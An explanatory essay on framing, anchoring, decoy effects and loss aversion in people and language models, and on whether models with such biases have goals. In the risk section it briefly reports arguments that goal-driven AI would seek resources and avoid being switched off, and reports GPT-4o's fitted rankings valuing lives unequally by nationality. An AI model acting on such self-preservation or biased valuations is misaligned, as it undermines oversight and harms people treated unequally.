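# Framing effects and decision biases in people and language models

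## The classic decision biases and how they are measured

Psychologists say people show a decision bias when their choices or estimates regularly break a simple rule of consistency. They usually test for biases with short written problems called vignettes, and in recent years researchers have given the same vignettes to large language models. Much of this work concerns the framing effect, anchoring, the decoy effect and loss aversion. Models often shift their answers much as people do, and researchers disagree about whether a system that answers this way could have anything like a goal.

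### One disease, two descriptions

A framing effect is a change in choice when the same outcomes are described in different words, typically as gains or as losses. *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) gives the standard example. It asked 152 students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease likely to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes. Under Program A, "200 people will be saved". Program B offered a one-third probability of saving all 600 and a two-thirds probability of saving nobody. Most students (72%) chose A. Another 155 read the same story with the programmes reworded. Under Program C, "400 people will die", while Program D offered a one-third probability that nobody would die and a two-thirds probability that all 600 would. Only 22% chose C.

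If 200 of 600 people survive, 400 die, so A and C describe the same programme, as do B and D. The expected number of survivors is 200 in every case. A person may reasonably dislike gambling with lives and choose the certain programme, and expected utility theory (the standard account of rational choice, in which a chooser weighs the value of each outcome by its probability) allows for that. But anyone who dislikes the gamble in the first version has the same reason to dislike it in the second. Description invariance is the rule that equivalent descriptions of the same options should lead to the same choice. Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, treats it as a basic principle of classic decision theory and attributes much of the early excitement about framing to its apparent violation.

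A shift in choice breaks the rule only when the two descriptions are equivalent. If one politician presents aid to the poor as a humanitarian duty and another presents it as a spending problem, they draw attention to different facts about the policy, so a voter can respond differently to the two without breaking any rule of logic.

The usual measure is the framing gap, which is the share of people choosing the safe option under gain wording minus the share choosing it under loss wording. In the 1981 experiment, the gap was 72 minus 22, or 50 percentage points. Each student saw only one version, so the experiment did not directly show anyone choosing inconsistently. But if the two groups were alike, at least half of the students would have chosen the safe programme under gain wording and the gamble under loss wording.

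Wording can change how many people choose the sure option without changing what the majority chooses. Kühberger gives the example of an experiment with 30 people per version, in which ten choose the sure option under gain wording and three under loss wording. The 23-point gap is statistically significant, yet most people gamble in both versions. Someone who looks only at the gap will report a framing effect, while someone who expects a majority for safety under gains and for risk under losses will report that half of the prediction failed. It is therefore useful to report the share choosing the sure option in each version.

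Later studies still found the effect, but it was smaller than in the 1981 study. Kühberger's 1998 meta-analysis of more than 100 studies and about 30,000 participants found an average effect of d = 0.31. (Cohen's d is the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread within a group; by convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.) When Steiger and Kühberger repeated the analysis in 2018 and corrected for journals' tendency to publish only positive results, the figure rose to 0.52. The Many Labs project, which reran the problem in many laboratories and counted every result, found 0.60. *A meta-analytic review of framming effect*, by Piñon and Gambara, found 0.437 for risky choices of this kind in studies published between 1997 and 2003. The largest sample in Kühberger's later review, over 100,000 people in 49 countries, gave 0.61 on a closely related scale, on which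 the 1981 result is about 1.05.

Across more than 40 studies modelled on the disease problem, 63% of people chose the sure gain and 41% the sure loss, a framing gap of 22 percentage points. DeKay and colleagues, whose 2022 work Kühberger also reviews, varied many features of the problem, including what was at stake (lives, money, animals or crops), the probabilities (thirteen in all), the order of the options and the page layout. They found an average gap of about 26 points. The human benchmark for a language model is therefore a gap somewhere in the twenties, roughly half the famous figure. This benchmark is loose because the pooled effect ranged from d = 0.16 to d = 0.91 depending on the task and design.

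### Anchors and decoys

Anchoring is the influence of an irrelevant number on a later estimate. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Tversky and Kahneman described spinning a wheel of fortune in front of subjects to produce a number between 0 and 100. The subjects first judged whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then gave their own estimate. The median estimate was 25 for subjects who saw 10 and 45 for those who saw 65. The 20-point difference between the estimates was a little over a third of the 55-point difference between the anchors. On this measure, 0% would mean the anchors had no effect, and 100% would mean the estimates differed by as much as the anchors did.

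Tversky and Kahneman's explanation was that people start from the number at hand and adjust too little, which also covers cases where nobody supplies an anchor. They gave one group of high-school students five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and another group the same product written from 1 up to 8. The median guess was 2,250 for the descending version and 512 for the ascending one, while the correct answer is 40,320. A student who does the first few multiplications and extrapolates from there will start higher in the descending version. This is also a failure of description invariance, and because the problem is arithmetic, nobody can argue that the two descriptions mean subtly different things.

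The decoy effect is a shift in choices towards one option caused by adding a third option that is clearly worse than it. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, asked 153 business students to choose cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, film and television sets, with each option described by two numbers. One beer cost $1.80 a six-pack and had a quality rating of 50, while its competitor cost $2.60 and was rated 70, so neither was clearly better. The decoy was a beer that also cost $1.80 but was rated only 40. It was clearly worse than the 50-rated beer, but not clearly worse than the 70-rated one, which cost more.

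Most models of choice at the time assumed regularity, meaning that adding an option cannot increase the share of people who choose an existing one. The decoys violated this assumption. In one case, the share choosing a particular car rose from 44% to 66% when a decoy was added. Averaged over all products, the favoured option gained 9.2 points when Huber and colleagues compared different groups of students, but only 3 points when they compared the same students' choices two weeks apart. They attributed the smaller gain to students repeating their earlier answers. Only 2% of choices went to the decoy. Decoys that extended the range on the favoured option's weak attribute added 13 points to its share. Those that only filled in another level on its strong attribute added 4 points, which was significantly less and not statistically significant on its own.

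Of the four effects, this one occurs in the narrowest range of conditions. The 1982 experiment described every product with a pair of numbers, and later tests suggest that the effect depends largely on that format. It appears when a toaster oven is described by scores for durability and ease of cleaning. It typically disappears when people can taste the drinks they are choosing between, or when a photograph rather than a rating shows the quality of a hotel room. This limits how much the effect can explain about shopping. The limitation matters less for tests on language models, which nearly always receive options as text and figures, the format in which people are most susceptible.

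### Loss aversion and the value function

Loss aversion means giving a loss more weight than an equal gain. It is part of prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979 to describe how people actually choose under risk. Expected utility theory, as usually applied, evaluates outcomes by a person's final wealth, while prospect theory evaluates them as changes from a reference point that the person takes as neutral. Tversky and Kahneman illustrate the difference with a gambler who has lost $140 at the racetrack and is considering a $10 bet at 15 to 1 on the last race. If his reference point is his current wealth, he stands to gain $140 or lose $10. If it is his wealth that morning, he can break even or finish $150 down, which makes the bet more attractive.

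A value function v turns each gain or loss x into a subjective value. In the form that Tversky and Kahneman fitted in 1992 it reads:

- v(x) = x^0.88 for gains
- v(x) = −λ · (−x)^0.88 for losses, with λ = 2.25

The exponent below 1 bends the curve, so each further dollar or life adds less than the one before. The ratio λ (lambda) makes the curve steeper for losses than for gains, and λ = 1 would mean no loss aversion. The full theory also replaces probabilities with decision weights, which are higher than small probabilities and lower than moderate and large ones.

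If the probabilities in the disease problem are left as they are, the function gives a value of about 106 to saving 200 people for certain and about 93 to a one-third chance of saving 600, so the sure programme ranks higher. Under loss wording, 400 certain deaths come to about −439 and a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths to about −418, so the gamble ranks higher. This reversal doesn't depend on λ, which multiplies both options in the loss version and would leave their ranking the same if it were 1. The framing effect comes from the curvature of the function and a reference point that moves with the wording. A chooser could therefore show a large framing gap and no loss aversion, or the reverse, so the two need separate tests.

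Loss aversion shows up in bets that mix gains and losses. Take a coin toss that pays $6 on tails and costs $5 on heads. On average it earns 50 cents. For sums this small one can ignore the bend in the curve, and the subjective value of the bet is then

½ × 6 − ½ × λ × 5 = 3 − 2.5λ.

With λ = 1 this is +0.50 and the person should accept. With λ = 2.25 it is about −2.63 and the person refuses a bet that would make money on average. The break-even point is λ = 1.2. Experimenters can also estimate λ from a person's choices. *Mimicry Without Understanding* (Yechiam and Tarabeih, 2026) holds the gain at $6 and varies the loss. A chooser who accepts a possible loss of $4 but refuses one of $5 has a λ between 6/5 and 6/4, and the paper records the midpoint, 1.35.

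Researchers disagree about how large λ is in people. In *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024) pooled 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean of 1.955, with a 95% interval from 1.82 to 2.10. Other pooled estimates are lower. Walasek, Mullett and Stewart found 1.31 in 17 studies of lotteries with gains and losses. For consumers' choices between brands, the Healthcare Economist blog post *Kahneman and Tversky’s Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024) cites a figure of 1.49, or 1.73 in a more elaborate model. Yechiam and Zeif reanalyzed Brown and colleagues' data using only lotteries that had equal-sized gains and losses and were not presented in a sorted order. They found 1.07, which is statistically indistinguishable from no loss aversion.

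Whether the average person takes the coin toss depends on the estimate of loss aversion. At 1.96, they value the bet at −1.90 and readily turn it down. At 1.31, they value it at about −0.28 and narrowly refuse. At 1.07, they value it at about +0.33 and accept.

Those who favour the low figure blame the design of the experiments. Many studies offer gains of up to $40 but losses of only up to $20, and a $20 loss may feel severe because it is the worst on the list. Loss aversion has disappeared in experiments that gave gains and losses the same range. *Moderating Loss Aversion*, an entry in FORRT's register of replications, lists five such studies by Zeif and Yechiam, with 2,001 participants. These studies presented the amounts in random order and found no loss aversion for small sums. Yechiam (2018) also argues that researchers over-interpreted much of the early evidence. However, Brown and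 colleagues report that few features of study design were substantially correlated with the estimates, which one would not expect if design were producing the result. Yechiam is also a party to the dispute, as an author of the 1.07 estimate, the five studies and the 2018 critique.

The low estimate of loss aversion seems well supported for small, evenly matched bets, but not for much else. A loss-aversion coefficient (λ) of 2.25 is therefore a poor human benchmark for tests on language models. A model with a λ of 1.1 might be less loss averse than people, or it might match people who face the same list of bets. Researchers can tell which only by testing people on that list too.

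### From vignette to prompt

A language model starts as a very large set of adjustable numbers. In pretraining, the first stage, an automatic procedure runs through an enormous body of text and adjusts the numbers so that the model gives more probability to the word, or fragment of a word, that comes next. The text is mostly human writing, which contains people's choices and the reasons they give for them, and very probably discussions of the disease problem. Instruction tuning then trains the model on examples of requests and good answers, so that it responds to questions instead of just continuing text. A conversational model answers directly. Some developers train the model further to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, which makes it a reasoning model.

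At each step of its answer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of text, and the software then draws one at random. Before the draw, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is a setting called temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Temperatures above 1 reduce the differences between likely and unlikely fragments, and temperatures below 1 increase them.

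Sampling temperature can change the measured size of a framing effect. Suppose a model answers with a single letter, and at temperature 1 it chooses the safe programme 60% of the time under gain wording and 40% under loss wording, a framing gap of 20 points. The same model would show a gap of about 28 points at temperature 0.7 and about 97 at 0.1. A gap measured at a very low temperature shows which option is more likely under each wording, but almost nothing about how much more likely it is. Two studies of the same model can therefore report different gaps just because they used different temperatures.

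To run a vignette as an experiment on a language model, the researcher pastes the text into a prompt, asks for a choice, records the answer and repeats this in new sessions with no memory of earlier ones. Yechiam and Tarabeih ran 100 sessions for each version of their problems on each of two models, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, at a temperature of 0.7, and treated each session as the counterpart of one participant. Qwen often gave rambling answers that didn't commit to an option, so they added an instruction to give only a final answer. In one study GPT-4o picked neither option in 3.5% of cases, and they scored those answers as halfway between the two. Unlike a hundred students, a hundred sessions all sample the same model, so running more of them only gives a more precise estimate of that model's probabilities for that exact wording.

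### What counts as a goal

Whether these measurements are relevant to goals depends on what "goal" means. Here, a goal is a fairly stable disposition to bring about certain outcomes across varied circumstances, which does not require consciousness or feeling. Goals in this sense can be studied by measuring outcome sensitivity as well as the framing gap. Outcome sensitivity is how strongly a chooser's decisions depend on which option has the better outcome, regardless of wording.

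People can care about money and still pursue it badly. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two choices together, one between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000, and the other between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. The most popular combination, chosen by 73%, was the sure gain and the risky loss. Only 3% chose the opposite pair. Added together, the popular pair gives a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite pair gives the same chances of winning $250 and losing $750, which is $10 better whatever happens. When the researchers showed these totals to 86 other people, all of them chose the better pair.

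The same puzzle arises when a language model picks the safe programme if outcomes are described as lives saved, and the gamble if they are described as deaths. It is complicated by the model having learned from the writing of people who choose in this way. The wording might be disturbing the choices of a system that still has goals, as seems to happen in people. The model might instead be echoing human text with no preference behind its choices. Or it might be responding to information in the wording, in which case "bias" is the wrong name for the shift. We therefore need to ask what evidence could distinguish these explanations.

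## The case that biased choosers can still have goals

People often choose differently when someone rewords their options, yet few would conclude that people have no goals. A patient may agree to an operation when the surgeon quotes a 90% survival rate and hesitate when the surgeon quotes a 10% death rate, but she wants to live in both conversations. Something similar could be true of a language model. In steps, the argument runs:

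1. People's choices shift with wording.
2. People have goals.
3. A chooser can therefore shift with wording and still have goals.
4. So a shift with wording cannot, by itself, show that a language model has no goals.

This is a parity argument, one that applies the same standard to people and models. Decades of experiments support the first premise, and hardly anyone disputes the second.

A framing gap doesn't rule out goals, but it can still be evidence against them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone thinks a model has a 50% chance of having goals, and expects a framing gap in 80% of systems with goals and 90% of systems without. Seeing a gap should lower their confidence that the model has goals only to 47%. If they expected a gap in just 20% of systems with goals, and still 90% of systems without, their confidence should fall to 18%. People are the best-studied systems with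 goals and they routinely show the gap, which favours the 80% figure over the 20% one. But people are only one kind of system, and nobody knows how common framing effects would be among other kinds.

Critics of research on model preferences sometimes seem to apply a double standard. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) contrast language models with humans, "whose values often show consistent patterns". They gave survey questions to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and varied whether the answer options ran up or down the scale and whether the model had to reply with a number or in words. These changes often moved the answers by more than 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a large shift because 0.114 is the standard deviation between countries in the human data. However, they compare models answering a reformatted survey with people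 answering an unchanged one. To find out whether models are less consistent than people, researchers would have to give people both formats too. Khan and colleagues cite evidence that the design of a rating scale also affects human answers.

### Why it matters for AI risk

Some well-known arguments about AI risk assume that an advanced system will have goals and pursue them across many situations. Such a system would have reasons to acquire resources and avoid being switched off, since both help with almost any goal. If a model's choices depend on wording, one might infer that it has no such goals and that the arguments don't apply to it.

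Parts of this reasoning have defenders. The essay *AI agents have contextual utility functions* argues that the values of current and future AI agents depend on context, so these agents are not obsessively devoted to one objective. (A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes.) In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, Goldstein argues from the architecture of language models that any system that chooses by predicting the next word must have intransitive preferences: it will prefer some x to y, y to z, and z to x. A trader could then charge it a small fee for each swap until it had the same item it started with. Goldstein presents this as a limit in principle on the agency of language models. The full argument, from framing effects to a lack of goals to a lack of danger, combines positions like these but is not the thesis of either work.

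A system whose goals depend on context could still cause harm. The forum post *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* treats a model's goal as dependent on the task someone assigns it. Such a system could pursue its goal skilfully for as long as the task lasted. Context dependence therefore weakens risk arguments that require a system to keep a single goal for years, but it does much less to weaken those that only require it to keep a goal through one long task.

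### How much rationality goals require

Whether an inconsistent chooser can have goals depends on what it means to have a goal. One influential answer is interpretationism, which *AI Wellbeing* (2025) attributes to the philosophers Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett. On this view, to have beliefs and desires is to behave in a way that others can interpret as rational given those beliefs and desires. If a man opens the fridge and takes out the milk, we explain this by supposing that he wants milk and believes there is some in the fridge.

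Davidson and Dennett both allowed for irrationality, which matters here because no consistent set of desires explains a framing effect. Davidson held that an interpreter can recognise a creature's mistakes only if most of what it thinks and does makes sense, so only a largely rational creature can be irrational. On that view, anyone who calls a model's framing gap irrational, and not merely irregular, already assumes that the model has aims. By Dennett's more practical test, a system has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent. His example was a chess computer, whose moves an opponent predicts by assuming that it wants to win. That assumption remains useful even if the computer sometimes blunders.

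Christopher Cherniak stated the weaker requirement most explicitly. In *Minimal Rationality* (1986), he argued that a creature with a given set of beliefs and desires must take some, but not necessarily all, of the actions they make appropriate. No finite mind could be perfectly consistent. Checking 100 independent beliefs for contradictions by brute force would mean going through 2^100 combinations of true and false, which would take about 40,000 years on a computer that checked a billion billion combinations a second. But a chooser that never took any action appropriate to its supposed goals would not have those goals. Cherniak's condition rules out that extreme but doesn't specify exactly how many lapses are too many.

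If goals require only this much, Goldstein's result is a weaker reason to doubt that models have them. People can be exploited too, as Tversky and Kahneman's paired bets showed. The important questions for a model are how often its preferences are circular and how much is at stake when they are, and a proof that some circular preferences must exist doesn't settle either one.

Several philosophers have applied interpretationism to language models. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, discuss it as a possible explanation of how models can use new names to refer to things. In their formulation, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, explain that on this view a system desires the goals that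 its actions promote and believes whatever would have to be true for the actions to promote them. David Chalmers, in a passage that *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) quotes, notes that if the view is correct, language models plausibly have beliefs and desires. Goldstein and Levinstein are more cautious and do not find the evidence decisive.

Lederman and Mahowald stress that interpretationism allows very simple creatures to have desires and does not require consciousness or intelligence. Dennett was willing to apply it even to thermostats. If a thermostat qualifies, the fact that a language model also qualifies is little evidence about whether it would pursue anything difficult. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, set a stricter standard for belief, which includes uniformity across domains and coherence, or something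 very close to coherence. A model that expressed a belief in conversation but ignored it when writing code would fail the uniformity criterion. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, deny that models can plausibly have the kinds of intentions that literal meaning requires. The parity argument applies only to objections based on inconsistency, so it does not rebut those who deny that models have intentions on other grounds.

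### Separating the frame from the outcome

An invented example shows how a chooser can be heavily biased and still care about outcomes. Suppose that the chance of choosing option A over option B is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s × d ± f))

where d is the value of A minus the value of B, s is outcome sensitivity, and f is a push from the frame. The push counts as positive when the wording favours A and negative when it favours B. This is a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. With f = 1.5, three choosers would behave as follows. Each cell gives the chance of choosing A when the wording favours A, then when it favours B.

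| Value difference (d) | Sensitivity 1 | Sensitivity 0.1 | Sensitivity 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82%, 18% | 82%, 18% | 82%, 18% |
| 2 | 97%, 62% | 85%, 21% | 82%, 18% |
| 4 | 99.6%, 92% | 87%, 25% | 82%, 18% |

When the options are equally good, changing the wording lowers the rate at which all three choosers pick A from 82% to 18%. When A is better by 4, the chooser with a sensitivity of 1 picks it nearly every time under either wording, while the chooser with a sensitivity of 0 still follows the wording alone. The chooser in the middle column, with a sensitivity of 0.1, shows why the amount of incoherence matters. It responds to outcomes, but so weakly that it would be a stretch to say it has a goal.

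If value means expected survivors, d is 0 in the disease problem, so the standard test falls in the one row where the three choosers behave identically. A researcher could tell them apart by changing the outcomes, but not by repeating the same test. For example, the sure programme could still save 200 people while the gamble's chance of saving all 600 drops from one-third to one-tenth, so that it saves 60 on average. A chooser that cares enough about lives should then mostly take the sure programme, whether the text mentions people saved or people dying.

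The push in this example is larger than the typical push in people. If we treat each group of people as a single chooser, the 1981 result corresponds to a push of about 1.1, and the pooled result of later studies to about 0.45.

Researchers already use similar formulas to study models. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fits choices with a Boltzmann rule, which for two options is the logistic function above without the frame term. It adds a rate of lapses, or random choices. Lapses move the result towards 50–50, whereas a frame shifts it in a particular direction. In an analysis that pooled both wordings and had no term for the frame, a framing effect would therefore look like noise.

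GPT-4o also shows the predicted pattern when the bias comes from the order of the options. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked it to choose between $3,000 and a car, and it picked whichever was labelled A. At $10,000 it took the money in both orders, and at $1,000 it took the car in both orders. They interpret the habit of picking A as a learned way of expressing indifference when the prompt forces a choice. As evidence, they report that a model's preferences are more consistent with each other when they average its answers over both orders. A constant bias towards A would produce the same improvement, because averaging cancels it out. Under both explanations, the label decides the answer only when the options are close in value.

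### Coherent preferences in language models

The car example comes from a much larger study of whether models have coherent preferences. Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, ranging from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid impact that devastates the Earth. They showed pairs of these to 18 open and 5 proprietary models and told each model to answer only "A" or "B". For most experiments they asked each question ten times at a temperature of 1 and averaged over both orders of the two options.

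They then fitted a utility function to each model's choices. Their method gives every outcome an average utility μ and a spread σ, and the probability of preferring x to y is

Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ is another S-shaped curve, similar to the logistic. If the fitted utilities predict choices that played no part in the fitting, the model's preferences are coherent in the sense that one ranking accounts for most of them.

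The predictions became more accurate as models grew. Among the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a circle of the kind Goldstein describes, whereas random answers would produce circles in 25% of triples. Larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the average utility of its possible results. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Some of the rankings were disturbing, such as GPT-4o's, which implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

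These results show that a model can be coherent over a wide range of outcomes, which is more than the parity argument establishes, but they don't show that its choices are immune to framing. One robustness check varied what the paper calls framing, but only by rewording the question, for instance from "Which option do you prefer?" to "Which of these choices would you select?" GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini gave very similar rankings across these versions and across seven languages. The check did not redescribe any outcome as a loss instead of a gain, so it did not test description invariance. Averaging over both orders also removes one known inconsistency before the analysis begins. A model could have well-ordered utilities by this method and still show a large framing gap.

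### How the question affects the answer

The main published criticism is that results like these depend on how researchers ask the question. Khan and colleagues revisited the finding about nationalities by asking GPT-4o to compare lives in every pair of 11 countries. GPT-4o favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale that forced it to lean one way, but chose "No preference" for every pair on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint.

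Forced choice therefore seems to account for at least some of the apparent ranking, but GPT-4o may still have a preference. Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that the model may deny favouring any country's people if asked outright, and a model trained to sound fair would be expected to answer "No preference". People can also sincerely say they have no preference between two groups and still lean towards one when they have to choose. The two studies also measured different things, since Khan and colleagues averaged ratings and did not calculate how many lives the model would trade.

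Neutral answers are common beyond this case. *Mind the Gap* (2026) describes tests that let 24 models answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" when asked about their preferences. Depending on the model, between 48.2% and 100% of the answers were neutral. A forced-choice test would have recorded a preference in place of each neutral answer.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, kept the forced choice and changed the outcomes instead. They reasoned that if a model prefers A to B, it should normally also prefer an improved version of A to B. They took 100 outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each, making 100 ladders of seven rungs. They paired each rung with 30 other statements and ran 20 trials per pair. They then checked whether a higher rung on a ladder ever won a smaller share of trials than a lower one against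 the same statement.

Across 16 model configurations, an average of only 59.5% of these sequences never fell. The share ranged from 10.1% for a version of GLM-4.5 with pretraining only to 80.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning on. The models could recognise the improvements, since they picked the better option 97.3% of the time when asked to choose between two rungs of the same ladder. Larger models did not reliably do better, as GPT-5.4 Mini scored higher than the full GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning. This is evidence against the claim that coherence grows with scale, although developers often train small models on the outputs of larger ones, which complicates comparisons by size.

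The headline figure is hard to interpret because the test is too strict in one way and too lenient in another. It counts one small dip anywhere in the seven rungs as a failure. But it counts a level sequence as a success, so a chooser that gave the same answer however much the outcome improved would score 100%. Claude Opus 4.6 had some of the highest scores, though its average win rate was nearly flat from the worst rung to the best. A separate test found an overall trend in 77.2% of sequences. The results suggest that most of these models respond to outcomes, but that something else often disturbs their choices. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that each comparison may trigger a different response to framing.

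The disturbances varied by topic. With reasoning switched off, the average score was 68% for outcomes about life and species, but only 40% for religion and 38% for personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models may be reproducing disagreements in their training text. This is close to the imitation objection, the claim that a model's biases reflect the human text it learned from and so are not evidence that it has preferences of its own.

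### From preferring to pursuing

We know that people have goals from their behavior, not from questionnaires. They make plans, work at them for years, and try another method when the first one fails. Someone who falls for the disease problem may also have spent a decade training as a doctor. The second premise of the parity argument rests on this evidence, which is about people. To show that a model has goals, researchers need the same kind of evidence about the model.

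Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. They first repeated the preference tests on seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, and obtained utilities that predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical incidents, and to translate from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. In one version the outcome ranked high in that model's preferences, and in the other it ranked low. A panel of language models compared the entries without being told which outcome each was written for.

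The preferred outcomes made no detectable difference. Entries written for a high-ranked outcome won 51.2% of the decided comparisons (95% interval 48.7% to 53.6%), and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. The tasks did leave room for better work. When Zhou and Ackerman added a direct appeal to make an effort, entries won 76.8% of comparisons and improved reliably in 25 of the 28 combinations.

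The models may not have believed the sponsor's promise. A person who doubted that a good essay would save lives abroad might not try any harder either. But the consequences described in the prompt did sometimes matter. When the sponsor was going to fund something harmful, the entries won only 40.5% of comparisons against entries written with no sponsor, even after Zhou and Ackerman removed outright refusals. Developers had probably trained the models to reject the causes Zhou and Ackerman chose, so the result may reflect a trained reaction to harmful content rather than a judgement about consequences.

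If a goal is a disposition to bring about outcomes, even a coherent ranking of outcomes is weak evidence of one if it never affects a model's work. In these tests, the models' work responded to requests for effort and to harmful purposes, but not to the outcomes they had ranked highest. The experiment covers only single pieces of writing, so a preference might still influence which actions a model takes during a long task.

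## The case that models only copy human bias patterns

A system that predicts human text well will reproduce human choices, whether or not it wants anything. At each step of pretraining, a model incurs a penalty of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the text that actually came next. Suppose the training text included the answers of many people who had read the disease problem, and 72% of those who saw the gain wording picked the safe programme. If the model gives the safe answer a probability of p, its average penalty is

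−0.72 ln p − 0.28 ln(1 − p).

Suppose a model is trained on answers in which 72% of people pick the safe programme under the gain wording, and it gives that choice probability p. Its average cross-entropy is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and is lowest, at 0.59, when p is 0.72. If only 22% pick the safe programme under the loss wording, the best value of p there is 0.22. A model that learned both values would show the 50-point framing gap that Tversky and Kahneman found, even if it had no preference about whether anyone lived or died.

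Real training text is messier than this. It probably contains more commentary on the experiment than raw answers, and later training changes how a model responds, so we shouldn't expect an exact match with the human figures. But the imitation objection requires only that human-like biases be an unsurprising result of learning from human text.

### A likelihood ratio near 1

The objection can be put as a comparison of two hypotheses. On the first, the model has preferences of its own. On the second, it only copies. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence on the first hypothesis divided by its probability on the second, and it determines how far the evidence should move someone:

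odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio.

In the previous section's invented example, someone expected a framing gap in 80% of systems with goals and 90% of systems without. The ratio is about 0.89, so their confidence fell only from 50% to 47%. The imitation objection is a reason to expect a ratio near 1 for language models, because those with preferences and those that only copy learned from the same text.

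A bias in an animal is much better evidence of preferences than the same bias in a model, because the animal had no human answers to copy. If the same person expected a comparable bias in 50% of species with preferences and 2% of species without, the likelihood ratio would be 25, and observing the bias would raise their confidence that the species has preferences from 50% to 96%.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch makes a similar comparison about sentience, the capacity to feel. In IEEE Spectrum's *Worry About Sentient AI—Not for the Reasons You Think*, he argues that when an animal's behaviour suggests sentience, the best explanation is that it is sentient. A language model's behaviour has another possible explanation, because its training data may contain everything it needs to be persuasive. Birch calls this the gaming problem. Built In's *Testing for Sentience in AI* describes the same two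 possible explanations for signs of sentience in an AI system, that it is sentient or that it has learned how to persuade us.

Schwitzgebel and Pober generalize this point in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*. They argue that we should assume by default that aliens who behave in sophisticated ways are conscious, since otherwise humans would be inexplicably lucky to be conscious. They don't extend this assumption to systems designed to mimic the superficial signs of consciousness. In his blog post *New in Draft* (2024), Schwitzgebel counts current language models such as ChatGPT and Claude among these systems. The argument is about consciousness, but the same reasoning applies to preferences, because inferring either from behaviour usually assumes that the behaviour was not copied.

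A ratio near 1 also means that the bias is hardly evidence against preferences, which was the parity argument's conclusion. The objection therefore supports only the modest claim that the disease problem cannot be used to determine whether a model has preferences. The stronger claim, that models only copy, would need evidence that is more likely if they do than if they don't.

### Playing a participant

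In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) deny that the model underlying a chatbot has any beliefs, preferences or goals of its own. They suggest that it plays a character instead. A company that builds a chatbot typically gives the model a hidden script introducing a helpful assistant, and the model continues the conversation as such a character plausibly would. On this view, a model that threatens a user or pleads for its survival is playing a part that appears many times in its training text.

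On this account of decision biases, a prompt containing the disease problem resembles a page from a psychology experiment, so the model produces the most likely continuation, which is a participant's answer. Researchers rely on much the same ability when they use models to simulate populations of survey respondents.

The comparison to an actor is imperfect because an actor chooses one character in advance. Shanahan and colleagues prefer to describe the model as maintaining many possible characters, each with some probability, and narrowing the range as the conversation goes on. They illustrate this with a game of 20 questions. A person playing the game picks an object and answers accordingly, but a model can answer each question consistently without having picked one. If the user asks the model to reveal the object and then regenerates that reply, it will sometimes name a different object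 that fits the same answers.

A model could lack a preference in the same way. Each answer would make sense given what came before, but the answers wouldn't come from an underlying ranking of outcomes. The coherent rankings that Mazeika and colleagues found in the largest models are hard to explain on the extreme version of this view. A defender could reply that later training has taught those models to play one character nearly all the time. But as the character becomes more constant, playing it differs less from having its dispositions.

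The account also has a limit, which its authors acknowledge. They focus on the base model, which is the model after pretraining but before any reinforcement learning (training that adjusts a model according to scores for its own outputs). They say it is unclear how reinforcement learning affects the metaphor, and that the line between the model and its characters may start to break down. Almost every model in the experiments on decision biases has had some kind of further training. In slides on the mimicry argument, Pober and Schwitzgebel (2024) describe an intermediate case, in which mimics start to evolve independently of the species they imitate. A model trained extensively on the results of its own actions may be comparable.

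### Centaur, a model trained to predict choices

Centaur is the clearest example of a system built to copy human choices. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, rewrote 160 psychology experiments as text, with 10.7 million choices by about 60,000 people. They then trained Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, to predict those choices. This extra training scored the model only on how well it predicted the participants' responses. It added parameters equal to 0.15% of the original model's and took about five days on one graphics processor.

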